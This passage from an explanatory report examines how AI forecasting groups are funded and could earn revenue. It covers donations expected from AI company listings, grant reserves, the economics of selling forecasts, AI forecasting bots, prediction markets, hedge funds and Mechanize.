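Most of this wealth is in unsold shares. While a company is private, its shareholders can usually sell only when the company permits it and a buyer is available. Once it lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy the shares, although founders and employees often have to wait about six months before selling. A donor can then give shares directly to a foundation or donor-advised fund. Under American tax rules, a donor who has held the shares for more than a year can generally deduct their full market value and avoids the tax due on the gain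 in a sale. The foundation or fund sells the shares and makes grants, possibly years later.

Neither company had listed by early September 2026. In *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) expected the listings soon, and Smith wrote that both companies planned them for later in the year. If Anthropic lists in December 2026, its employees have to wait six months to sell shares, and a funder then takes two to four months to investigate and pay a grant, the first money would reach a forecasting group between August and October 2027.

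Estimates of how much money will arrive differ widely. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that annual spending of 10% of those assets would be roughly $40 billion. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* draws on Ransohoff's work but gives about $50 billion a year. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $300 billion over several years.

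Some of these figures are total assets and others are annual spending, so readers can't compare them directly. The amount available each year also depends heavily on how quickly funders spend. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $18.5 billion on Ransohoff's figure, while donor-advised funds have no legal minimum. And every estimate involves guessing what the companies will be worth and how many people will keep their promises. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) rightly treats the $40 billion as a projection that depends on both listings.

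Even 0.1% of the $40 billion would transform the field. It would bring in $40 million a year, about four-fifths of all the donations Epoch AI has listed since 2022. But forecasters will have to compete for the money. Fortune describes a campaign against factory farming that has already raised $2.3 million and whose organisers hold dinners for AI company employees. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, who lead a charity in the San Francisco area, want the new millionaires to support existing nonprofits.

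Coefficient Giving is well placed to direct some of the money. Its co-founder Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that it changed its name to mark becoming an organisation for many donors. But when asked how large it might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

### How groups protect themselves

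A reserve gives an organisation time to find another donor. When Forethought appealed for funds in 2025, it had enough money to cover its smaller budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue at that level until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. Since a complex grant can take six months to arrange, an organisation with a year's reserve has time to be rejected once and try again. Coefficient Giving and Longview, a group that advises donors, had also endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to people in their networks, which may help it reach donors with new wealth from AI.

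Groups with longer grants don't have to apply for money as often. FRI's three-year grants let it hire people for longer than an annual grant would. Epoch AI received a large general support grant roughly once a year from 2022 to 2025, then waited 18 months for the much larger one in October 2026. If Epoch AI spent about $317,000 per person a year, as Forethought does, the new grant would pay for its 2025 staff of 21 for about 3.4 years, though it will probably use some of the money to grow.

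A multi-year grant doesn't protect an organisation if the funder can't pay. The news organisation ProPublica had one from another Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future. In November 2022, according to Fortune, the foundation put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. Money already received is safer than money promised, but, as Effective Ventures found, the recipient may have to return it if the donor goes bankrupt.

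Having several donors protects a group if one of them changes their mind, but it helps less if they all lose money at once. In 2022, for example, FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell. The new donations would create a similar risk, and Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. If AI shares crashed, donors would have less to give, and a group that holds AI shares in its reserve, as Epoch AI does, would also lose some of its savings. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, so it would gain less directly from a boom.

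Earned income can replace some donations. Epoch AI tries to charge its clients at least as much as industry consultants would, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. But its clients in AI and investment might cut their research budgets too if AI shares crashed.

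## Can the work be sold as a service?

Investors, governments and AI companies already pay for some of this work, such as forecasts, training and data, and one small group says it earns most of its income from client projects. The field as a whole still depends on donations, though. A good forecast can be worth millions of dollars to the right buyer, but much of that value goes to people who never pay for it.

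### What a forecast is worth to a buyer

A forecast is worth the result a buyer can expect when deciding with it, minus the result they can expect without it. Suppose a company is considering building a factory that would gain $50 million if demand is high and lose $50 million if demand is low, and the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, the expected result is zero whether the company builds or not.

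Now suppose the owner can buy a forecast that is right 70% of the time. Half the time, the forecast will be for high demand. The owner then builds, with a 70% chance of gaining $50 million and a 30% chance of losing it. The other half of the time, the forecast will be for low demand, and the owner doesn't build and loses nothing. So:

Value = 50% × (70% × $50 million − 30% × $50 million) = $10 million

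An owner who cares only about the average result should pay up to $10 million for this forecast, which is right 70% of the time. A perfect forecast would be worth $25 million, and one that is right half the time would be worth nothing. Someone with a 1% stake in the project should pay at most $100,000 for the 70% forecast.

An accurate forecast has no value to a buyer if it can't change their decision. If the owner already thinks high demand is 80% likely, they will build without any advice and expect to gain $30 million. A forecast of low demand from the same source would lower that 80% to about 63%, and building would still be the better choice, so this owner has no reason to buy the forecast.

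A probability alone may also leave a client unsure what to do. The Swift Centre, a small forecasting group, says in *Our Services* that people can find it hard to grasp what a 58% chance means. It therefore also estimates an event's causes and consequences and talks clients through the results. This makes the forecast more useful but takes more of the forecasters' time.

### Why sellers capture so little of the value

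A published forecast is a public good, so its seller can collect little of what it is worth. Suppose ten companies in different countries each face the factory decision above, and one forecast covers them all. The forecast is worth up to $100 million to the ten together, but if one pays for it and the seller publishes it, the other nine get it free. Selling it privately to each company would bring in more, but anyone who couldn't or wouldn't pay would go without. That is a serious drawback for a nonprofit that exists to inform the public.

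Some buyers want their forecasts kept private. An investor profits from knowing something before the rest of the market does, and Good Judgment tells financial firms that being ahead of the crowd gives them "the inside track on the markets". If the company published the same forecast for everyone, prices would adjust and most of the advantage would disappear. A health ministry loses nothing when other ministries see its forecast of an epidemic, so it has much less reason to pay for exclusive access.

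Buyers also can't judge a forecast before they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Sellers usually deal with this by pointing to their past accuracy, but a short record is weak evidence of skill. If 17 forecasters each answered 20 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, on average about one of them would get at least 14 (70%) right.

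Forecasters can build a longer track record within a few years by answering questions about elections or wars, but that record may not show how well they forecast long-range questions about AI. Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI capabilities, often underestimating progress. He was replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post that set off a long debate about whether forecasting deserves its grants.

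Confidential work makes it harder to build a reputation. Rosenberg said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and had advised senior American national security officials, but that it couldn't share many of the details. FRI mainly shares these cases with its funders, which may help it win another grant, but a new client can't check much of its record.

The largest benefits of a forecast may go to people who don't pay for it. An AI company buying a forecast of the bioterrorism risk that GovAI modelled would consider its legal liability, its reputation and the cost of safeguards. Most of the people whom better safeguards would save have no dealings with the company, so saving them adds little to what it will pay. Governments can buy forecasts on the public's behalf, but a country with 1% of the world's population, like the investor with a 1% stake, would get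 only a small share of the benefit.

### Good Judgment and the Swift Centre

Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the team that won the American intelligence tournament, has the clearest commercial offer in the field. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* describes a network of nearly 200 superforecasters who work on clients' questions. Subscribers to FutureFirst see all its probability forecasts, with daily updates, commentary and past trends. Other clients pay for forecasts on their own questions.

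A subscription spreads the cost of a forecast over many buyers. Going by FRI's payments, the labour for five or six questions would cost roughly $5,000 if all 60 superforecasters on its expert panel answered a survey at $83 each. Good Judgment may pay different rates, and it also has to write the questions and find customers. A hundred subscribers could share a $5,000 cost at $50 each, while a client with a private question would have to cover all of it. Even the full $5,000 would be small compared with the $10 million at stake in the factory example.

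Good Judgment also runs private workshops for organisations, public workshops for individuals and an online course. A journalist for Entrepreneur attended a two-day workshop with about 12 people, one of them from the US Department of Defense. The workshop also helped the company recruit, since talented participants came a step closer to joining its network. Training avoids part of the trust problem because clients can practise the method during the session and don't have to rely on any particular forecast.

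Good Judgment lists no prices for these services and invites buyers to schedule a consultation. The company must have customers to have stayed in business, but no first-hand or audited revenue figure appears to be public, so it is unclear how many it has or how much they pay.

*Superforecasting in a nutshell*, an introduction to the method, suggests that smaller organisations are the natural customers. A body as large as the CIA makes enough forecasts to find and train its own superforecasters, while a smaller one can hire proven forecasters from Good Judgment or a competitor such as Hypermind. This is bad news for sellers, because the organisations with the most at stake could often do the work themselves. Some buy anyway, including Google DeepMind, which has its own strategy staff but has hired both Epoch AI and the Swift Centre.

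The Swift Centre mostly sells its forecasters' time. Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* describes three projects:

- Google DeepMind had developed tests of AI capabilities and wanted to know how future systems would perform on them. The centre's forecasters worked on the question directly with the client, and the forecasts went into a published paper.
- Metrea Aerospace wanted to understand the risks to its business in a volatile region. Its own experts joined the centre's forecasters in a temporary team, which met both online and in person.
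- Open Nuclear Network brought technical experts together for a conference. The centre taught them some principles of forecasting, ran practice exercises and helped them produce estimates.

Metrea's representative praised the forecasters for working out what the probabilities "would actually mean for our business", and said the process had also been good training. The Swift Centre chose which testimonials to publish, so they don't show how satisfied its typical client is. They do give some idea of what clients value, which includes interpretation and training as well as the probabilities themselves.

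A representative of the Swift Centre, commenting on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, said that most of its earnings had come from projects like these and that it had not received millions in funding. This seems inconsistent with the $2 million from the FTX Future Fund recorded in *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*. The centre may have returned some of the money after FTX collapsed, or the representative may have meant only other funders. Published accounts would settle this, but the Swift Centre describes its services and case studies without giving prices or revenue.

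### Metaculus

Metaculus built a large public website, mostly with grants, before it made consulting a priority. According to an EA Forum entry, it had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy by August 2022 and over $300,000 from another source. Open Philanthropy supported it again in April 2023 and later recommended $2.75 million to improve the forecasting platform, according to its *Metaculus platform development 2024* (2024). With $750,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, the total is about $9.4 million, excluding the 2023 grant.

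In an advertisement for a head of consulting, Metaculus said it wanted consulting to become "a sustainable revenue stream" that supports its mission. It reported growing demand from governments, charities, think tanks and corporations, and it already had deals for the new head to close. *Head of Consulting Services*, another version of the advertisement, describes consulting as a core part of the company's strategy. The new head would find clients, negotiate contracts, oversee the work, and create pricing models and standard procedures for taking on clients. The consulting business is probably young if it still needs all this, despite the reported demand. Because Metaculus is a company, it could offer the new head shares as well as a salary.

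Metaculus also offers to test clients' AI models on forecasting questions and to run public or private tournaments for forecasting bots. A client can therefore pay to learn how well its own system forecasts without buying predictions from Metaculus.

Some clients may be looking for forecasters as well as forecasts. A forecaster who commented on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* said that the investment firm Bridgewater was in its third year of paying for a contest on Metaculus. A few of the top students had gone on to internships, although the commenter didn't know whether their forecasts were the reason. If companies do recruit this way, some of their spending on forecasting will go to salaries rather than to forecasting organisations.

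Metaculus gives no revenue figure in either advertisement, and no audited figure appears to be public, so outsiders can't calculate from public information how close it is to replacing its grants.

### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI is more open about its clients. It lists 17 collaborations and consultations with 13 organisations between 2024 and 2026, though it may leave out those worth less than $30,000. The table groups them by type of client.

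| Type of client | Organisations | Listed projects | Clients and examples of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 5 | 9 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Blitzy; mostly tests of AI models |
| Public bodies | 3 | 3 | EU AI Office and a UK ministry (consultations); the UK research agency ARIA (data on generations of chips) |
| Investors | 2 | 2 | Bridgewater's AIA Labs (consultations); Sequoia Capital Global Equities (trends in AI training) |
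| Nonprofits and universities | 3 | 3 | Electric Power Research Institute, Stanford's AI Index and METR; joint reports and a benchmark |
| **Total** | **13** | **17** | |

Nine of the 17 projects involved testing models or building and checking tests, including the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. A company can use a test result immediately, but it may have to wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. Epoch AI's clients seem more willing to buy testing than forecasts, although the list doesn't show how much each project earned.

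Clients can pay a retainer for regular access to Epoch AI's experts, who respond within 24 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*. They might ask about a new model or request a forecast of the AI market. Epoch AI names the EU AI Office, Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater's AIA Labs among its current and former clients. It also offers to monitor data centres privately, including sites that its free database doesn't cover. The free database works as advertising, because clients can judge the research before they pay for something tailored to them.

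Epoch AI prefers projects with public results, though it makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Its report with the Electric Power Research Institute on AI's demand for electricity can help any power company that reads it. Publishing results partly solves the public-good problem, because one organisation's project informs everyone else. But it also limits the market, because a client that wants an advantage over its competitors will pay less for a public report or hire a consultancy that keeps its findings private.

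Epoch AI matches consultants' prices so that it doesn't accidentally use donations meant for public research to subsidise clients such as investment firms. It doesn't publish its fees or total client revenue on these pages, but American charities have to report such income in public tax filings, so the total should be available there.

If each project brought in $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, Epoch AI would need to sell about 43 projects a year to replace the $8.57 million it received in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, its main donor. It lists 17 projects over about three years. Taking on 43 a year would also use much of the staff time that the grants now free for public research.

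### Should useful forecasts find paying customers?

Critics of forecasting grants sometimes treat the shortage of customers as evidence against the forecasts. They argue that thousands of companies depend on predicting demand, prices or new laws and already pay consultants well for advice, so these companies should be eager to buy forecasts if they were as useful as forecasters believe. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, written by a forecaster who once ranked first on the play-money market Manifold, makes a similar argument about where the money goes. He expects that if forecasting worked very well, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions, but he says it has gone mainly to platforms and tools.

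The usual reply is that the person who decides whether to buy a forecast is often not the person who benefits from it. For example, a manager with a 1% stake in the factory project would gain $100,000 from a forecast worth $10 million to the company. If the forecast has a one-in-four chance of discrediting a plan the manager has championed, and the embarrassment would cost them $1 million in future pay, their expected loss is $250,000. That is more than they would gain, so they are better off without the forecast even if it is free. A manager may also dislike having their predictions on record, where colleagues can compare them with the results.

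This reply is plausible, but sellers could use it to explain any lack of customers. It is less convincing for people who own their companies outright. They would keep the full $10 million and have no boss to embarrass them, so they should be willing to pay. Investment firms should be better customers too, because their returns already measure how good their decisions are. Good Judgment's pitch to financial firms and Epoch AI's two investment clients fit this pattern, but without revenue figures nobody can tell whether investors buy more than other companies do.

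The field may also have few clients partly because few people have tried to find them. The Swift Centre's representative thought that forecasting had probably received too much money overall, and that funders had spent most of it on platforms and research. Helping institutions use forecasts in their decisions "was just never funded". Metaculus's search for someone to build up its consulting business is consistent with this explanation, but the Swift Centre sells forecasting projects and so has an interest in the argument.

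If good forecasts often fail to sell, a lack of sales is weak evidence that a forecast is useless. For example, say 70% of useful forecasts and 95% of useless ones fail to sell, and a forecast starts with a 50% chance of being useful. Failing to sell lowers that chance only to about 42%, while selling raises it to about 86%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how often useless forecasts sell. A persuasive salesperson could sell more of them, which could make a sale much weaker evidence of usefulness.

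A sale also doesn't prove that the client made a better decision. The Swift Centre says in its account of the Google DeepMind project that the published paper helped the company "firm up their position of influence". That may well have been worth paying for, but a forecast can add to a company's influence without changing what the company does. An investment firm that sponsors a contest to find interns may not use any of the contestants' predictions.

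The willingness-to-pay test is least informative about work that organisations choose to give away. SemiAnalysis sells the kind of data-centre information that Epoch AI gives away, so companies clearly will pay for it, and Epoch AI earns no subscription income from its database because it chooses not to charge. Rosenberg thinks, more broadly, that funders should compare FRI with policy think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. That comparison is fair for FRI's free expert surveys, but it is a weaker defence of a private forecast sold to a single company, which receives most of the benefit and can judge for itself whether the forecast is worth the price.

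## Can it become software, a market or an investment?

Consultants have to do new work for every fee, so their income rarely grows much faster than their number of staff. Software, markets and investment funds don't have that limit, and people in or near the forecasting field have tried all three, along with games and spin-off companies. Some have made a lot of money, but mostly by selling something other than public forecasts about advanced AI.

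### Software for estimates and research

QURI, the small nonprofit that makes forecasting software, has two main tools. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers. Someone who expects a project to last three to nine months and cost $20,000 to $40,000 a month can enter both ranges. The program draws thousands of random values from each, multiplies them in pairs and shows how likely different total costs are. Squiggle is a programming language for the same kind of calculation and suits larger models.

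Ozzie Gooen, who started QURI in 2019, decided not to turn either into a business. He thought the market was small and that a company would probably have to change direction to reach a bigger one. He also doubted that Squiggle offered a large company enough, especially as language models improved. He mainly wanted to help researchers in and around effective altruism, and suspected that concentrating on sales would get in the way. He was more motivated to work with nonprofits than to pursue corporate contracts.

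QURI is therefore a poor test of whether this software could have made money, because nobody seriously tried to sell it. Grants weren't easy to get, even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. In 2026 Gooen accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, and QURI stopped developing new software. It has no full-time employees but has enough money to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle running for at least four years.

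Elicit also began inside a nonprofit, Ought. Elicit announced that it had raised $9 million from investors and become an independent public benefit corporation. Ought said independence would let Elicit raise money and expand, and it kept a stake in the new company, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*. The charity can therefore benefit if Elicit succeeds, without running a software business.

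Elicit makes an AI assistant for researchers, who may need to search the literature every week. Far fewer people need to model their uncertainty that often, which probably made Elicit easier to sell to investors than Squiggle would have been. Elicit raised $9 million, but that doesn't show that its customers pay enough to cover its costs.

### AI forecasters as a product

FutureSearch, the company whose forecasters contributed to *AI 2027*, sells forecasts. FutureSearch's *The Opportunity* describes how its system looks for good bets on prediction markets. A language model first discards unsuitable questions, for about one cent each. Six AI agents then research each remaining question on the web in parallel. For example, one looks at the current situation and another at how often similar events have happened.

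For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can score them until 2040. Alexander is also not fully independent of FutureSearch, since both worked on *AI 2027*.

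A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI forecasts cost far less, but whether they can replace human ones depends on their accuracy.

AI systems now forecast better than the general public. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median member of the public at first ranked second but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the remaining gap between several AI systems and superforecasters could be due to chance. But FRI last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

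Metaculus used fresh human forecasts. Between January and April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters competed against the ten best bots on 99 questions. For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the professionals is:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and professionals tied. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots averaged −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened, a score of −1.25 corresponds to professionals giving it just under 61%, and a score of −20.03 to about 73%. The spring gap was small enough to be luck, but nine of the ten professionals each scored higher than every bot.

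An AI then won the summer Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. But luck matters a lot in a single tournament, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the superforecasters in FRI's 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, while in normal practice they do better by discussing questions and revising their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. FRI had found that one older model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it was given.

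Good Judgment has an interest here, but copying is a real problem for anyone buying a forecast on a question that already has a market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price ForecastBench had given them. None, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat that price after allowing for the number of tests. On such questions, a client could often do as well by reading the market price.

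### What cheap forecasts do to prices

A seller would have to sell 1,250 forecasts at $8 each to earn as much as from one at $10,000. Selling at $8 could still be a good business, because people would ask questions they would never pay $10,000 to have answered. An organisation with $10,000 to spend could forecast the results of every project it was considering instead of only the largest.

Competition will probably push the price of a simple probability close to the cost of computing it. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A start-up that charges much more than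 a chatbot subscription therefore has to keep improving its forecasts or offer something else.

A forecasting company can use better information or fit its service to a client's decisions. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system specialised data from behind paywalls. It also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for new regulation and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky said hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they can act fast when they expect to make money.

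*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that using forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. If so, human forecasters could still charge for choosing questions and explaining answers once AI does most of the research. Good Judgment already uses AI to help generate questions and write reports, though it always keeps people involved in client work.

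AI forecasting systems are least proven on the questions that matter most for AI policy. Alexander reports that about a year earlier FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. FRI's researchers thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than the best superforecasters. Like human forecasters, AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Selling cheap AI-generated forecasts of AI capabilities in 2035 could spread the same error to more customers.

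### Prediction markets

Prediction markets sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as roughly 60% likely. The exchange earns a fee on trades and doesn't need to forecast anything itself.

Kalshi, an American exchange, has generally charged a fee per contract of 7 cents × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars. The fee on a 50-cent contract is 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the buyer's stake. Polymarket, its main rival, charged nothing on most markets for years and began introducing fees more widely in 2026. It could afford to wait because investors were eager to fund its growth. In October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the company.

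Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that trading volumes were $40 billion to $50 billion a year as of December 2025, though the estimate comes from Foresight Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency. An average fee of 1% on $45 billion would bring in $450 million a year, about nine times all the donations Epoch AI has listed since 2022.

Prediction markets also get around the public-good problem, because traders pay for the forecast and everybody else can read the price free. This works well for some important questions, such as Federal Reserve decisions. Kalshi's prices on those decisions are about as accurate as professional forecasts and change immediately with the news, while the New York Fed surveys large bond dealers only every six weeks. But much of Kalshi's measured advantage in accuracy came from a single Fed meeting in September 2024, according to Fortune.

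Manifold is much smaller and uses play money. Anyone can create a market there, including on questions too obscure or distant for Kalshi. It has sold play money to users, and it added a version with cash prizes in 2024 but withdrew it in 2025. Donors and investors connected with effective altruism, including the FTX Future Fund, have given it millions of dollars. Manifold doesn't appear to publish accounts showing whether it covers its costs. Free accounts and a wide choice of questions attract forecasters, but they have little reason to buy much play money because they can't withdraw it.

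### Why long-range AI questions trade badly

Suppose a contract bought in 2026 pays $1 in 2040 if AI can do every job by then, and that everyone agrees the chance is 70%. A trader could instead earn 5% a year on a safe investment. If the exchange pays no interest on deposits, the contract is worth:

70% × $1 ÷ 1.05¹⁴ = about 35 cents

Someone who reads the price as a probability would think traders gave the event a 35% chance, when their real estimate is 70%. The opposite contract, which pays if AI can't do every job, has a 30% chance of paying and is worth about 15 cents.

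The market might not produce a price at all. One of the two contracts must pay $1 in 2040, so the exchange has to collect $1 from the two buyers now, even though $1 paid in 2040 is worth only about 50 cents today. Two traders could both expect to beat the safe investment only if one were about 99% sure that the event would happen and the other about 99% sure that it wouldn't. The ordinary disagreement that sustains a market for a few weeks isn't enough over 14 years.

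An exchange can address this by paying interest on deposits, as Kalshi has done since 2024. If the exchange paid the full 5%, the contract in the example would be worth 70 cents again. At 3%, it would be worth only about 53 cents. Traders could also sell before 2040, but the next buyer would face the same problem for the remaining years.

Interest doesn't solve the problems specific to AI. Somebody has to decide whether AI can do every job, and traders can win or lose money on the exact wording. Alexander complains that people exploit rules that don't match what a question was obviously meant to ask. Some outcomes also change what winning is worth. Nobody can collect on a correct bet that AI will kill everyone, and if AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar may matter less to the winner.

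Exchanges have little reason to put up with these difficulties. If an exchange earns $1 per bet, it makes $728 from someone who bets $100 every week for 14 years, but may make only $1 from someone who puts $100 on a 2040 question. Sports results and short-term price movements suit its business much better.

Even questions that resolve within a year can have very few traders. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes two bets FutureSearch made on Kalshi. FutureSearch's system gave OpenAI an 85% chance of having the top-ranked AI model that year, while the market price implied 59%, and FutureSearch bet $4,167. If the system's estimate was right and FutureSearch paid 59 cents a contract, the expected profit was about $1,800 before fees. The system and the market were even further apart on the number of SpaceX launches, at 39 percentage points, but FutureSearch could bet only $60 because hardly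 anyone was offering to trade.

The most striking success has the same limit. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. He told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money like that again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others were now competing for the rest. FutureSearch's account, which started with $100,000 in June 2026, had gained 6%, or $6,000, by September. That is a good return for three months, but it wouldn't pay one researcher for long.

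### Investing in the forecast

The stock market is far larger and better suited to long-term forecasts. A shareholder who expects AI to need vast amounts of electricity by 2035 can profit before then, because power companies' shares rise as soon as other investors start to agree.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later awarded Epoch AI a grant through Manifund, made the best-known attempt to profit from AI forecasts. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that companies would build enormous data centres to reach it. He then started a hedge fund with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned about 6%.

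According to the Journal, the fund bought shares in semiconductor, infrastructure and power companies that stood to gain from AI, and it had also invested in Anthropic. Its regulatory filings that year listed options on the chipmaker Intel and shares in Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that also rents data-centre space to AI companies. Under American rules, these quarterly filings must list most of a large investment manager's US-listed shares and some options, but they can omit stakes in private companies and short positions, which gain when a price falls.

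Half a year's return is also weak evidence that Aschenbrenner is right about AGI. The fund could do very well if companies merely believed in AGI enough to build data centres, and it could lose money if AGI arrived when he expects but investors had already paid too much for the shares. Its holdings tend to rise and fall together, so one boom in AI spending could make many of its decisions look good at once.

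Still, no other route pays as much for a correct view. Hedge funds have traditionally charged 2% of the money they manage each year plus 20% of profits. On those terms, the manager of a $1.5 billion fund that gained 10% would earn $60 million in a year, though Aschenbrenner's terms may differ.

As with forecasts sold to financial firms, the profit depends on secrecy, which is a drawback for everyone else. Suppose a forecaster discovers that a share priced at $100 is worth $150. She can make up to $50 million by buying a million shares before telling anyone, but she makes nothing if she publishes first and convinces other investors, because the price rises to $150 before she can buy. Once she owns the shares, she has a reason to publish, but only the parts of her research that would raise the price.

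Aschenbrenner published his essays for free, and they helped make his name before he raised money for his fund. A fund can publish its general view and keep its choice of shares private. Governments may learn from the essays that electricity could become scarce, but the fund has no reason to tell them which supplier it expects to run short first.

### Games and training

Tabletop exercises look like a natural extension of the workshops Good Judgment already sells. AI Futures Project said that people heard about its exercises only from satisfied participants, and that it planned several in 2025 for senior officials in Washington. But it described the exercises as something for donors to fund and gave no price.

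The cost of an exercise is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If one takes 16 hours of staff time to prepare and run, it would cost around $2,800 at Forethought's average of about $176 an hour. That is $200 to $350 for each of the 8 to 14 players, and many companies pay more for a day's training. But the project most wants to reach people who influence AI policy, and fewer of them might come if they had to pay.

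Intelligence Rising, an older role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI, is closer to a packaged product. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, runs it as a workshop for organisations. Games like this still need skilled facilitators, so running many more workshops means training more of them. A boxed version could sell much more widely, but players would have no expert to tell them whether the Chinese government in their game is behaving plausibly.

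### Mechanize

Mechanize moved furthest from its founders' earlier work. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, launched the company in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work. It builds simulated workplaces and tasks in which AI systems can practise. A system might try to fix a bug in a large program, and an automatic test scores the result. The AI developer uses the scores to reinforce whatever worked.

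Building Mechanize's product takes many of the same skills as building a benchmark, but the product helps to improve a model rather than measure what it can do. AI companies will pay for that because better models earn them money quickly.

The launch angered some people who had supported Epoch AI's research because they thought it would help society prepare. Oliver Habryka, whose nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure built the *AI 2027* website, said the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research was feeding directly into work on more capable AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objected to the goal of automating most labour. He accepted that companies would gain hugely from it, but expected most people to be much worse off.

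Besiroglu replied in a TechCrunch interview that automation would bring explosive growth and much higher living standards. He argued that even if wages fell, people could receive income from rents, dividends and government payments. The company argued in a later essay that economic pressure makes full automation inevitable, so refusing to build the technology would do little to stop it.

The first reply depends heavily on who owns the automated companies and whether governments share the gains, because people with no property or investments can't live on rents and dividends. The second reply is hard to reconcile with the hope that Mechanize will bring the benefits sooner. The company deserves much credit for the benefits only if it can speed up automation, and in that case it can also leave less time to prepare for the harm.

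### What has sold, by buyer and time horizon

The table includes the tests and training from the previous section. The time horizon is how long buyers usually wait before they can use the product or profit from it.

| Output | Main buyers or users | Time horizon | Has it sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and practice tasks for AI | AI companies | Days to months | Yes |
| Research assistant | Researchers | Immediate | Yes, though its profitability is unclear |
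| Forecasting workshops | Companies and individuals | Immediate | Yes |
| Short-range forecasts | Hedge funds, companies and governments | Days to about a year | Yes, but sellers publish little about revenue |
| Bets on sports, prices and elections | Individual traders and bots | Minutes to months | Yes, in very large amounts |
| Shares chosen using a view of AI's future | Fund investors | Can sell at any time, though the view covers years | Yes |
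| Guesstimate and Squiggle | Mostly nonprofit researchers | Immediate | No, grants paid for most of the work |
| AI tabletop exercises | Officials and AI company staff | Months to years | Mostly grant-funded |
| Public scenarios and forecasts for 2030 or later | Officials and the general public | Years to decades | Hardly at all |

A long-range forecast can make money if the buyer can act on it early. Aschenbrenner's investors are betting on events years away, but they can profit next month if other investors come to agree with him. A labour ministry that uses a 2035 forecast to plan retraining has no comparable asset to sell. It would have to pay now for benefits that may arrive under a different government, and it can usually read someone else's forecast for free.

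## Do funders and clients influence the findings?

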